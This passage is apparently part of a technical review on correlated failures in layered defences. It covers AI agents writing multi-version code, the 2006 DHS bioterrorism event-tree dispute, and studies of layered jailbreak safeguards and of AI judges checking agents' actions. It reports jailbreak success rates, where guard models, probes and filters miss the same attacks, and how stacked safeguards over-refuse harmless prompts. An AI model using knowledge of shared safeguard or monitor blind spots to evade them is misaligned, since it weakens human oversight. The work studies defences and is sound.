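| Number expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

Both experiments used a million inputs. The agents' 429 joint failures are 3.7 times the number expected if the programs failed independently, and 29 standard deviations above it, so these programs did not fail independently either. The ratio is smaller than in 1986, but one version accounted for more than half of all the agents' failures, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Ron and colleagues found 419 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone, where about three would be expected if the programs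 failed independently.

The agents' failures overlapped heavily. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1), and in 87 of those pairs the two versions came from different agent systems. Using different programming languages did not remove the overlap either.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, that circle is larger than the smallest one, so a program can wrongly decide that the points do not fit. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for a less common fault involving angles, where the wording is ambiguous, but the circle mistake looks like an ordinary error that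 clearer wording might not prevent.

Ron and colleagues also present the drop from 387 failures to 131 as strong evidence that voting helps. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the worst version, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved little on them. The agents' single versions were better than the students' on average, but the agents' majorities of three were worse because so many versions contained the same mistake. This comparison is rough, since the two teams may have drawn their random inputs differently. Ron and colleagues also tested only one specification and ran each configuration once, with models that developers have since replaced.

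### Errors that language models share

A broader study of generated code also found that failures were not independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. A majority vote among five programs solved 91 percent of the problems completely, compared with 88 percent for a single program. This gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

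*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Pairs of accurate models agreed substantially more often, as did pairs with the same developer or base architecture. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that Goel and colleagues, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, also found that models' errors become more alike as capability rises.

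Models also make similar errors in forecasting, as they do in code and test questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too. Unless the questions in the human studies were much more predictable, the models' errors were far more alike than people's usually are.

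These studies show that models' errors overlap, but not how much of the overlap comes from similar training and how much from questions that are hard for any model. A developer who wants one model to check another's work needs to know how much the check helps, whatever causes the overlap. For code, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checking model misses the first model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. If it misses 30 percent of the first model's flaws and 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 3, and multiplying the two models' separate error rates would make the pair look three times safer than it is. The independent flaws have to be realistic, because obvious ones would raise the ratio even if the two models shared no weaknesses.

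## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment and adversaries who choose

The software experiments used random inputs, so a fault that appeared on one input in 10,000 caused few failures. A person trying to make the program fail would search for that input. This difference between random inputs and deliberate choices mattered in 2006, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. Terrorists, like Schneier's safe-breaker, can change their plans when they see a defence.

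A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on biodefence. The first assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from terrorist use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the committee advised against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it. DHS accepted many of the committee's recommendations but rejected this conclusion and the main criticisms behind it. Specialists argued for several more years about how to represent an attacker's choices.

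### Seventeen stages and thousands of probabilities

According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), the tree had 17 stages, arranged roughly in the order of an attack. Twelve were choices by the terrorists, such as how often to attempt an attack and what kind of target to pick. The other five were chances for the United States to intercept or detect the attack.

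Each stage had several possible outcomes, and the probability of an outcome could depend on what had happened at earlier stages. Groups of experts agreed on an expected probability for each outcome and gave some indication of the range around it. Analysts turned these estimates into probability distributions. A computer then drew a value from every distribution and calculated the whole tree with those values, repeating this 500 times for each biological agent to show how uncertain the result was.

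About 5,400 probabilities could generate up to 350 million paths for a single biological agent. Many paths ended early because the attempt failed or the authorities stopped it, and the trees that DHS calculated had between 1,184 and 192,928 paths.

Separate models estimated how many people would die at the end of each path. The risk from an agent was the sum, over all its paths, of

P(path) × expected deaths on that path.

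A typical path had a probability of around one in ten billion and led to tens of thousands of deaths. A path with 50,000 deaths would therefore add only 0.000005 to the expected number of deaths, and analysts added up thousands of such contributions to get the total. They then weighted each agent by the probability that terrorists would choose it, and divided every result by the total risk from all 28 agents so that the average risks added up to 1.

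### Choices treated as chance events

The committee's main objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The probability of each choice could depend on earlier choices, but not on the consequences of the choice itself. If scientists discovered that a biological agent was far more or less deadly than they had thought, the estimated deaths would change. The probability of terrorists choosing it would stay the same, even though a terrorist who learned of the discovery might well choose differently.

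The committee therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each of the attacker's choices instead of taking it from experts as an input. To estimate that probability well, an expert would have to think through the attacker's entire decision, including all the alternatives, and the committee saw no evidence that the experts had done so.

Five committee members also used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) wrote that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aircraft as its weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths, they argued, would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing than the committee's main objection, because any event becomes improbable when an analyst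 describes it in enough detail, and adding up the probabilities of all the paths restores the total. The estimate would have been badly wrong only if the experts had also underrated the whole group of similar attacks.

### Excess detail and a wrong formula

The committee considered much of the model's detail useless. If an expert thinks the probability of an outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the overall probability is 20 percent. The committee showed that only such averages affect the expected number of deaths, and recommended asking experts for single probabilities rather than distributions. DHS replied that officials could see from the distributions how uncertain the ranking was, which a single list from 1 to 28 would have hidden.

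The committee's shortcut works across several stages only if the experts' errors at those stages are independent. Suppose the same experts were either too low or too high on two steps, so that it is equally likely that both steps have a probability of 10 percent or that both have a probability of 30 percent. The chance of completing both steps is then 5 percent, the average of 1 percent and 9 percent. Multiplying the two average probabilities, 20 percent each, gives only 4 percent. The difference of 1 percentage point is the variance, which is also the extra term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for software. DHS drew its values independently, so its 500 repetitions left this effect out as well.

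The committee also criticised an epidemic model that tracks people from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered, which needed data that did not exist for many of the agents. Replying to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) objected that the committee had reviewed a model proposed for the 2008 assessment. The 2006 assessment had used this approach for only six of the 28 agents.

The clearest mathematical error concerned repeated attacks. Suppose a group has succeeded once, each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the series ends with the first failure. The expected number of successful attacks is then

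1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ).

If λ is 0.9, this comes to 10. The assessment's formula gave about 1.25, and the contractor's proposed correction gave 91. DHS acknowledged the mistake but said it did not affect the published results, because it changed the frequency of all attacks and cancelled out when analysts divided by the total risk. That is right if the multiplier was the same for every agent. The committee thought the repeated-attack stage should be removed anyway, because a detected attack would change most of the other probabilities in the tree.

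Because each agent's risk was divided by the total, a new detector that cut the deaths from every agent to a third would not change any of the published figures. DHS answered that the officials who used the assessment had wanted relative risks, and that removing the division would be trivial. Relative risks are enough for deciding which agent to study first, but not for judging whether a defence is worth its price.

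### How the worst attack changes with the defence

*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* shows why fixed probabilities can mislead someone who is buying defences. Committee member Gerald Brown wrote this appendix with Carlyle and Wood, two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School. Their invented example has three possible attacks and three defence programmes. The table shows the expected damage from each attack under each defence, before any effort to limit the damage afterwards.

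| Defence | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All equal |
| Programme A | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | Attack 1 |
| Programme B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Attack 2 |
| Programme C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | All equal |
| A and B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Attack 3 |
| B and C | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Attacks 1 and 2 |

Programme A halves the damage from attack 2, but an attacker who has seen the defence chooses attack 1, which does as much damage as before. Under programme B, attack 2 does the most damage, and if the defender buys both programmes, attack 3 does the most. Each attack ranks first under one of these defences, so no single ranking made before the purchase can be right for all three defences.

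Suppose an event tree gave each attack a fixed probability of one in three. Expected damage would appear to fall from 10 to about 7.3 under Programme A and to 7 under Programme B. But if the attacker picks the worst remaining attack, Programme A does not reduce the damage at all, and the damage under Programme B is 8.

In the example, the purchase that looks best also changes. Programmes A and B together cost 5, the same as programme C, but they limit the worst damage to 5, compared with 6 for C. Spending 8 on B and C does no better than buying A and B.

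Brown and colleagues then add a step in which the defender limits the damage after an attack, using whatever the earlier spending made available. With a budget of 3, this reduces the worst expected damage from 8 to 6.5. The defender must divide effort between attacks 2 and 3, because concentrating on either would make the other more attractive to the attacker.

### Decision trees and games

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) compares three ways to represent an attacker who makes choices. The simplest is to convert the event tree into a decision tree from the attacker's point of view. Each of the attacker's choices would become a decision node, while American actions would remain chance events because the attacker cannot be sure of them.

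An analyst calculates a decision tree from its ends back to its start, taking the average at each chance event and the highest expected damage at each decision. Suppose one option would cause 100 deaths and another 1,000, and experts give them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. The event tree gives 370 expected deaths, while the decision tree gives 1,000. Schneier's earlier attack trees used a similar rule, in which an OR node takes the cost of the cheapest attack.

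The second proposal was the model behind the table. In this model, the defender invests, the attacker observes and attacks, and the defender responds. The main difficulty was the model's size. Brown and colleagues said that no existing technology could solve even three alternating stages of all-or-nothing decisions. They proposed merging the DHS tree's stages into two or three, and letting the attacker and the responding defender divide their efforts between options, which makes the calculation much easier.

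The committee's other alternative was a game in which the consequences of each pair of choices vary at random, so that analysts can see how much the best strategy depends on those consequences. Nobody yet knew how long this would take to compute for a realistic problem. The committee also recommended red teams, in which people play the attackers. Red teams can reveal options that a tree has missed, but they do not show how to divide a budget between defences.

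DHS thought that the decision tree and the investment model portrayed terrorists as too clever. Both assume that an attacker knows which early choices will eventually cause the most harm, although the government's own models could not always predict this. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect, but intelligence agencies already struggled to establish what terrorists were doing, let alone what they believed. Also, not all terrorists want to kill as many people as possible.

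The committee answered that an attacker with another goal, or with poor information, would do no more damage than the model predicted. The model therefore gives a safe upper limit on damage, but it is not a good guide to spending, because a government that prepares only for the worst attack may neglect a less harmful one that terrorists are much more likely to attempt.

### The defence of event trees

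DHS also denied that the 2006 assessment had ignored that attackers are intelligent. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied probabilities had discussed terrorists' aims and considered the likely consequences of each choice. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had argued at a 2007 meeting that probabilities could reflect such judgements. A probability can include an expert's view of what an attacker wants, but it describes the attacker's response to the defences the expert had in mind, so the expert has to estimate it again whenever the defences change.

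DHS had also run a simpler decision analysis alongside the event tree, which confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This agreement would be weak evidence about terrorists' choices if both analyses relied on the same judgments. DHS's complaint that the committee had changed its mind was stronger. In an interim report, the committee had called the method adequate but incomplete, even though it already knew that experts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' decisions.

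DHS commissioned two specialists, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to review the literature and poll leading risk analysts. From their findings, the department concluded that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst debatable. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) then answered Parnell and colleagues' criticism in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, published in the same journal as the criticism.

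A longer defence followed from Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Steve Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS. They argued that event trees remain a useful way to divide a terrorist attack into parts, provided that analysts handle the attacker's choices within the tree, and that other methods can help to supply the probabilities. They based their measure of risk on the product

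P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

Every probability, in their view, depends on what the person assessing it knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or an earthquake.

This resolves much of the dispute mathematically. In the example of the three attacks, an analyst can work out that attack 1 is the attacker's best choice under programme A and give it a probability of 1. The event tree then gives the correct expected damage of 10. Under programme B, the analyst gives attack 2 the probability of 1 instead. An event tree can therefore represent an attacker who responds to defences, as long as someone recalculates the probabilities for every defence under consideration, which the 2006 assessment did not do.

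### What the attacker may know

Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, who had also served on the committee, did not think recalculation was enough. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they pointed out that attackers may act on information the defender does not have, or even on the assessment itself. If terrorists avoid the attacks that the government ranks as most likely, publishing the ranking makes it wrong. If they instead trust the government's view of which attack is most likely to succeed, they will choose that attack, so even a ranking drawn up at random would prove correct.

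Keeping the assessment secret would not remove the problem. In one of their examples, a terrorist can choose between an easier plan with a 60 percent chance of success and a harder one with a 30 percent chance. Without any defence, either plan kills a million people if it succeeds. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths if it succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths if either succeeds to 200,000.

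A terrorist who cannot learn anything more will attempt the easier plan. Expected deaths are then 60,000 if the defender protects heavily against that plan, compared with 120,000 if the defender protects lightly against both plans.

Now suppose that the terrorist can find out in advance whether the easier plan would work, much as someone can test a jailbreak on an AI model before relying on it. If the plan would work, which has a 60 percent chance, the terrorist goes ahead. Otherwise the terrorist switches to the harder plan, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent. Heavy protection against the easier plan now saves 540,000 lives on average, with 180,000 expected deaths, while light protection against both plans saves 576,000, with 144,000 expected deaths.

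The defender's original probabilities were correct, but they gave the wrong answer because they described what the defender knew rather than what the terrorist would find out before choosing a plan. Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst result across all the possibilities is least bad. If the terrorist can research both plans and prefers the harder one when both would work, heavy protection against the easier plan leaves 342,000 expected deaths. Light protection against both plans leaves at most 144,000 in any of the three cases, so it is safer for a defender who does not know which case applies.

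They also show how past success rates can mislead. In their invented records, type B attacks were easier than type A attacks for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 91 percent of the time at type B and 50 percent at type A, while ordinary attackers succeeded 10 percent and 5 percent of the time. Overall, however, type A attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B attacks only 11 percent, because elite attackers had carried out nearly all the successful type A attacks. The overall rates make type A look like the one to defend against, but if a stronger defence against it drove both groups to type B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

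These examples prove that the errors are possible but don't show that they are common. A defender who knows little about terrorists' research still needs expert judgment to decide how wide a range of possibilities to consider.

### The 2008 assessment and later work

DHS corrected the formula for repeated attacks in its 2008 assessment. It also added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and effects on agriculture, as the committee had recommended. It continued to report relative risks, using a revised method that Pollock had helped to develop. The department planned to begin work on decision analysis in the 2009 budget year.

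Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the 2008 version would have altered the committee's findings. In 2009 DHS funded a small-business project to build a prototype that combined event-tree methods with simpler decision analysis and a model of intelligent adversaries. According to the project's description (Inknowvation, 2009), existing tools did not model such adversaries. In 2011 Brown and Cox found that the department was still promoting methods that relied on experts to estimate the probability of an attack.

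## Seven layered jailbreak safeguards tested separately and together

Developers of AI models also face adversaries who choose how to attack, and they often put several safeguards around a model so that if a prompt gets past one, another may still block it. As with duplicate pumps, the benefit depends on how often the safeguards fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once ranges from one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, to 10 percent, if the layers always fail together.

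Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much the failures of seven layered safeguards overlap in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They posted the study in August and a heavily revised version in November. Yang (2026) searched for earlier measurements of correlated failures inside such a stack for *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* and found only this one.

### Requests, prompts and the assembled stack

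Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that "overlap" can mean three different things. One is whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard. To measure this, testers attack each safeguard on its own, record which requests get through, and compare the lists. The prompts that get a request through may be completely different for each safeguard.

Another question is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. To find out, testers have to send identical prompts to both. These shared misses are the overlap in the formula for correlated misses, since a deployed stack handles one prompt at a time.

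A developer most needs to know how often an adversary gets through all seven safeguards combined, and testers can measure this only by attacking them together.

Suppose an adversary can get a request past either of two safeguards, but only with prompts that the other would catch. Both safeguards can fail on that request, but no prompt gets past both, so together they stop every attack. Comparing the lists of requests that get past each safeguard would make this pair look weaker than it is. Testing both safeguards on the same prompts can make a pair look stronger than it is, because those prompts come from attacks on something else. Even if 1,000 such prompts fail, an adversary who attacks the pair directly may find one that works. Safeguards may also affect each other when combined, which separate tests can't reveal.

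### The safeguards and the attacks

Two of the seven safeguards are statistical filters that check the prompt for unusual text. Two more are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The fifth is a guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies the prompt and the response. The last two change what the model receives instead of blocking anything. One adds text that encourages refusal, and the other runs several altered copies of the prompt and returns the majority outcome.

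Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards mainly on Vicuna-7B, which has little resistance to harmful requests, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses them much more readily. Both are 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters, and anyone can download them.

An automated adversary attempted 100 harmful requests from a benchmark, adapting its prompts to the safeguard it faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every attack three times from different random starting points, for 300 attempts per safeguard. As a control, they ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguard.

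Another AI model graded whether each response was harmful. It declined to grade 240 of about 8,000 responses, most of them successful attacks, so a second model graded those. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, while the graders judged 402 harmful. Using the researcher's labels would raise the miss rates by up to 6 percentage points.

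With no safeguard, the adversary succeeded in 74 percent of attempts on Vicuna. Five of the safeguards made almost no difference, with success rates between 72 and 75 percent. Running altered copies of the prompt reduced the rate to 65 percent, and the guard model reduced it to 3 percent.

### How much two runs agree with no safeguard

The guard model missed too few attacks for its correlations to be informative. For the 15 pairs of the other six safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the correlation of misses across requests, φ, was between 0.488 and 0.646. Pairs of runs against the undefended model also succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average φ of 0.620, so values this high don't necessarily mean that the safeguards share weaknesses.

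The highest value for a pair was 0.026 above that average. The three comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish any pair from the control. Using the researcher's labels instead of the graders' did not change this conclusion.

Independent safeguards would have a φ near zero, and these were still far from that. Most of the association arose because some requests got through much more easily than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs would predict. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. A different statistical method attributed 83 percent of the association to difficulty. On Llama-2, the adjustment removed only 34 percent, so the share due to difficulty depends on the model.

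The comparison with the control was also unlikely to reveal much about shared weaknesses. Five of the six safeguards hardly affected the attack, so comparing two of them was almost the same as comparing two undefended runs. Without the control, a φ of 0.6 between two safeguards that did almost nothing could have been mistaken for evidence of a shared weakness. The August version ran each attack only once and had no such control.

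### The same 800 prompts

To measure overlap on prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 100 final prompts from each of eight attacks, seven on the individual safeguards and one on the undefended model. They sent all 800 prompts to every safeguard and to the undefended model.

On Vicuna, one statistical filter and the early probe blocked no prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. As a result, they had a φ of 1 with each other and with the undefended model, but this doesn't show that they duplicate each other's protection. The other filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

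The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be a misleading measure of how much protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation (φ) of 0.965 with those of the undefended model because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. One of the filters blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, so its φ with the undefended model was lower, at 0.520. These results come from a single run, so how much they would vary between runs is unknown.

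### What separate tests predicted

The share of requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately also serves as a prediction for the whole stack. The table compares this composed estimate with the share that got through when the adversary attacked the assembled safeguards on Vicuna. The "If independent" column gives the product of the safeguards' separate miss rates.

| Safeguards | If independent | Composed estimate | Measured | Best single safeguard |
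|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal text | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One filter and altered copies | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, and so few attacks got through that the differences in the first row mean little. Without the guard model, the assembled stack missed 57 percent of attacks, which is four times the rate expected if the safeguards were independent and 10 percentage points above the composed estimate. The other six safeguards together improved on the best of them, but by less than half as much as the separate tests had predicted.

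None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards together missed 6.3 percent of attacks, while the best single safeguard missed 5.3 percent. The composed estimate was 1.3 percent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance explains at least part of it. An attack that fails on a request in one run may succeed in another, yet the composed estimate counts a request as a miss only if every separate attack on it succeeded. For example, two runs against the undefended model each succeed in about 74 percent of attempts. Given the correlation between their outcomes (φ = 0.620), both succeed on only about 67 percent of requests. Composing these runs would predict a miss rate 7 points too low, even though the model has no safeguards that could interact.

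The gaps for the four pairs were also between 7 and 9 points. The two filters together had a gap of 7 points, but they blocked so little that interaction is unlikely to explain it.

The estimate can also be too high. In the August version, six safeguards had a composed miss rate of 19 percent, but when the adversary attacked them together, it found no prompt that got past all six.

That test used stricter settings for some of the safeguards. When tested alone, one filter missed 35 percent of attacks. It missed 64 percent after the researchers set its threshold using a different collection of harmless text. The result of zero therefore shows only that one search failed against those settings.

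### Refusals of harmless requests

The evidence that the safeguards interact is much stronger for harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. When they tested the safeguards separately, at least one caused the model to refuse 60 of these prompts. With the safeguards combined, the model refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse.

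Nobody was searching for prompts and all three runs gave the same result, so chance in the attacks cannot explain this. The added text and the altered copies together produced refusals that neither had produced alone. They also changed the internal activity that the probes read.

If the safeguards had refused prompts independently, together they would have refused 81 percent. This is close to the measured 83 percent only because the independence assumption ignores two effects that nearly cancel. The safeguards often refused the same prompts, which lowered the total by 21 points, and their interactions raised it by 23 points.

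The guard model alone refused 26 percent of the harmless prompts and missed 3.0 percent of attacks. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled the false refusals, while the miss rate fell to 2.3 percent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because these prompts resemble harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals, the stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts. With Llama-2, it refused every harmless prompt in both sets, but Llama-2 without the safeguards refused half of the first set and 88 percent of OR-Bench.

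### A different adversary

The guard model's miss rate depended heavily on the adversary. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests on Vicuna with another automated adversary, which generates prompts differently and tried about 24 candidates per request, compared with about 720 for the original. With so few candidates, it succeeded against the undefended model in only 22 percent of attempts, compared with 74 percent for the original adversary. But it got past the guard model in 19 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent for the original.

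Since this adversary succeeded in only 22 percent of attempts without a safeguard, the guard model seems to have added little protection against it. The comparison is rough, because the attacks on safeguards had more opportunity to search than those on the undefended model. The guard model helped much more against someone who could use both adversaries. Based on the published counts, at least one of the two succeeded in 76 percent of attempts without a safeguard and in 21 percent with the guard model.

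With the new adversary, as before, no pair of safeguards had an average φ clearly above the undefended model's 0.296.

How well other safeguards worked depended even more on the attack. One of the filters blocked all 100 prompts from an older, fixed attack and none of the 100 from the original adversary. The middle probe blocked 89 percent of the harmful requests when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent them to Vicuna unaltered, but none of the original adversary's prompts.

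Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore conclude that a miss rate or a φ applies to a particular combination of stack, adversary and model, and that nobody should quote either without naming all three. The full stack's 2.3 percent depends mostly on a guard model that handled this adversary well, so it is weak evidence of how the stack would perform against the other adversary.

### Small old models and current safeguards

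The largest limitation is the age and size of the two models. Developers now train models much more extensively to refuse harmful requests, and the safeguards around them are different. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model family released in July, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it answers, scanning that can block unsafe output, and automated checks across conversations. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests. For its later Astra model, OpenAI describes combining trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection.

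Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested only single prompts, so their results do not cover longer conversations or agents that encounter malicious instructions in a document. Their method requires safeguards that fail fairly often. On Llama-2, where jailbreaks succeeded against the undefended model in only 15 percent of attempts, the three comparisons between undefended runs gave φ values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which were too scattered to serve as a control. Testing a current stack that very rarely misses an attack would take far more than 300 attempts.

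The safeguard results that developers publish often describe a single layer or the whole system. OpenAI ran its jailbreak evaluation of GPT-5.6 without the full production safeguards and describes it as measuring one layer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* finds that the best systems refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk biology prompts by combining safeguards in the model with others around it. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch.

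None of these figures shows how often the layers miss the same attacks. A developer could find out by sending every test prompt to every layer, including prompts that an earlier layer blocked, and then attacking the assembled system.

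## Rules and AI judges that check an agent's actions

Sending every test case to every layer is simpler for action controls than for jailbreak safeguards, because a control can judge a proposed action without changing the next control's input. In October 2026, Yang sent 1,119 agent actions with known correct verdicts to each of five controls, one set of written rules and four AI judges, to test whether a dangerous action that one control misses is also likely to get past the next. The correct verdict for 560 of the actions was to block.

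### What each control sees and returns

The rules come from AgentTrust, a program that inspects each action an agent proposes before the action runs. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presented the program in May mainly as protection against accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The October study used 174 rules, each a pattern that may appear in the text of an action. The rule layer returns one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" passes the decision to a person or a second policy.

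The judges are four general-purpose chat models: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each judge received an action's type, tool, content and settings, rated five kinds of risk, and returned one of the same four verdicts. Yang hid the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat. In a side test on one collection of actions, a DeepSeek model missed five dangerous actions when the descriptions were hidden and none when they were shown.

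The AgentTrust project produced all three collections of actions.

| Collection | Actions | Dangerous | Missed by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, used to tune the rules | 300 | 129 | 6.2% |
| Second, written later | 630 | 344 | 6.1% |
| Third, outside the rules' coverage | 189 | 87 | 52.9% |
| All | 1,119 | 560 | 13.4% |

When an action in the second collection revealed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the action, so the 6.1 percent applies to the repaired rules. The third collection covers cloud accounts, databases, software packages and other areas that the default rules do not target. A language model helped write it, and a person relabelled every action without seeing the original label. Yang kept only actions whose two labels agreed, which favours clear cases.

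### The same judge with two different partners

The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4 percent) and Opus missed 59 (10.5 percent). If they failed independently, about eight actions would get past both (0.134 × 0.105 = 1.4 percent). Seven actions, or 1.3 percent, got past both.

Haiku also missed 59 actions. Haiku and Opus missed the same 29 actions (5.2 percent). If their errors were independent, they would both have missed about six (1.1 percent).

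Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, the rules caught 52 and Haiku caught 30. The rules therefore complemented Opus better than Haiku did, even though they missed more actions than Haiku when tested alone. The correlation of misses (φ) was about 0.43 for Opus and Haiku and slightly below zero for Opus and the rules.

Using a judge from another company did not help much. Yang ran the DeepSeek model on the second and third collections, and its misses overlapped with those of GPT-5.5 and the Claude models about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

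Multiplying miss rates becomes less accurate as the number of judges grows. Multiplying the rates of all five layers gives about one dangerous action in 280,000 that every layer would miss. All five missed the same two of the 560, about 1,000 times that rate, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of dangerous actions, they miss gⁿ together. Solving for n gives

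n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32.

The second judge therefore added the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer. The 95 percent intervals are 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules with Opus and 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges. A count above 2 means the layers missed fewer actions together than the product predicts, but here the difference is only one action. More overlap between failures lowers the count but raises the beta factor used for pumps.

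The count has a lower limit, because two layers together cannot miss more than the better one misses alone. The limit is

ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g),

and the count reaches it when the other layer also misses everything the better layer misses. For two judges with equal miss rates the limit is exactly 1, and for the rules and Opus it is 1.06.

The lowest possible score can be much higher when the miss rates are far apart. Yang also tested a list of 50 text patterns that missed 85.7 percent of dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored between 1.91 and 1.97. These scores are close to independence, but they are almost no evidence about overlap because the lowest possible scores for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88.

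A high count also does not guarantee good protection. Two independent layers that each miss half of all dangerous actions have a count of 2 but let 25 percent through, while Haiku and Opus together have a count of 1.32 and let 5.2 percent through.

### How the mix of actions affects the result

The rules made 46 of their 75 misses in the third collection, where Opus missed only one action, judging by Yang's figures. Opus made nearly all its misses in the other two collections, where the rules did well. As in Littlewood and Miller's model, these opposite weaknesses lower the rate at which both miss the same action, when the three collections are combined.

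The rules and Opus may miss the same actions more often within each collection than the total suggests. If their misses had been independent within each collection, about four actions would have got past both, compared with the seven that did. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17), but it means that the close match between their joint miss rate and the product of their separate miss rates depends partly on how many actions of each kind Yang included.

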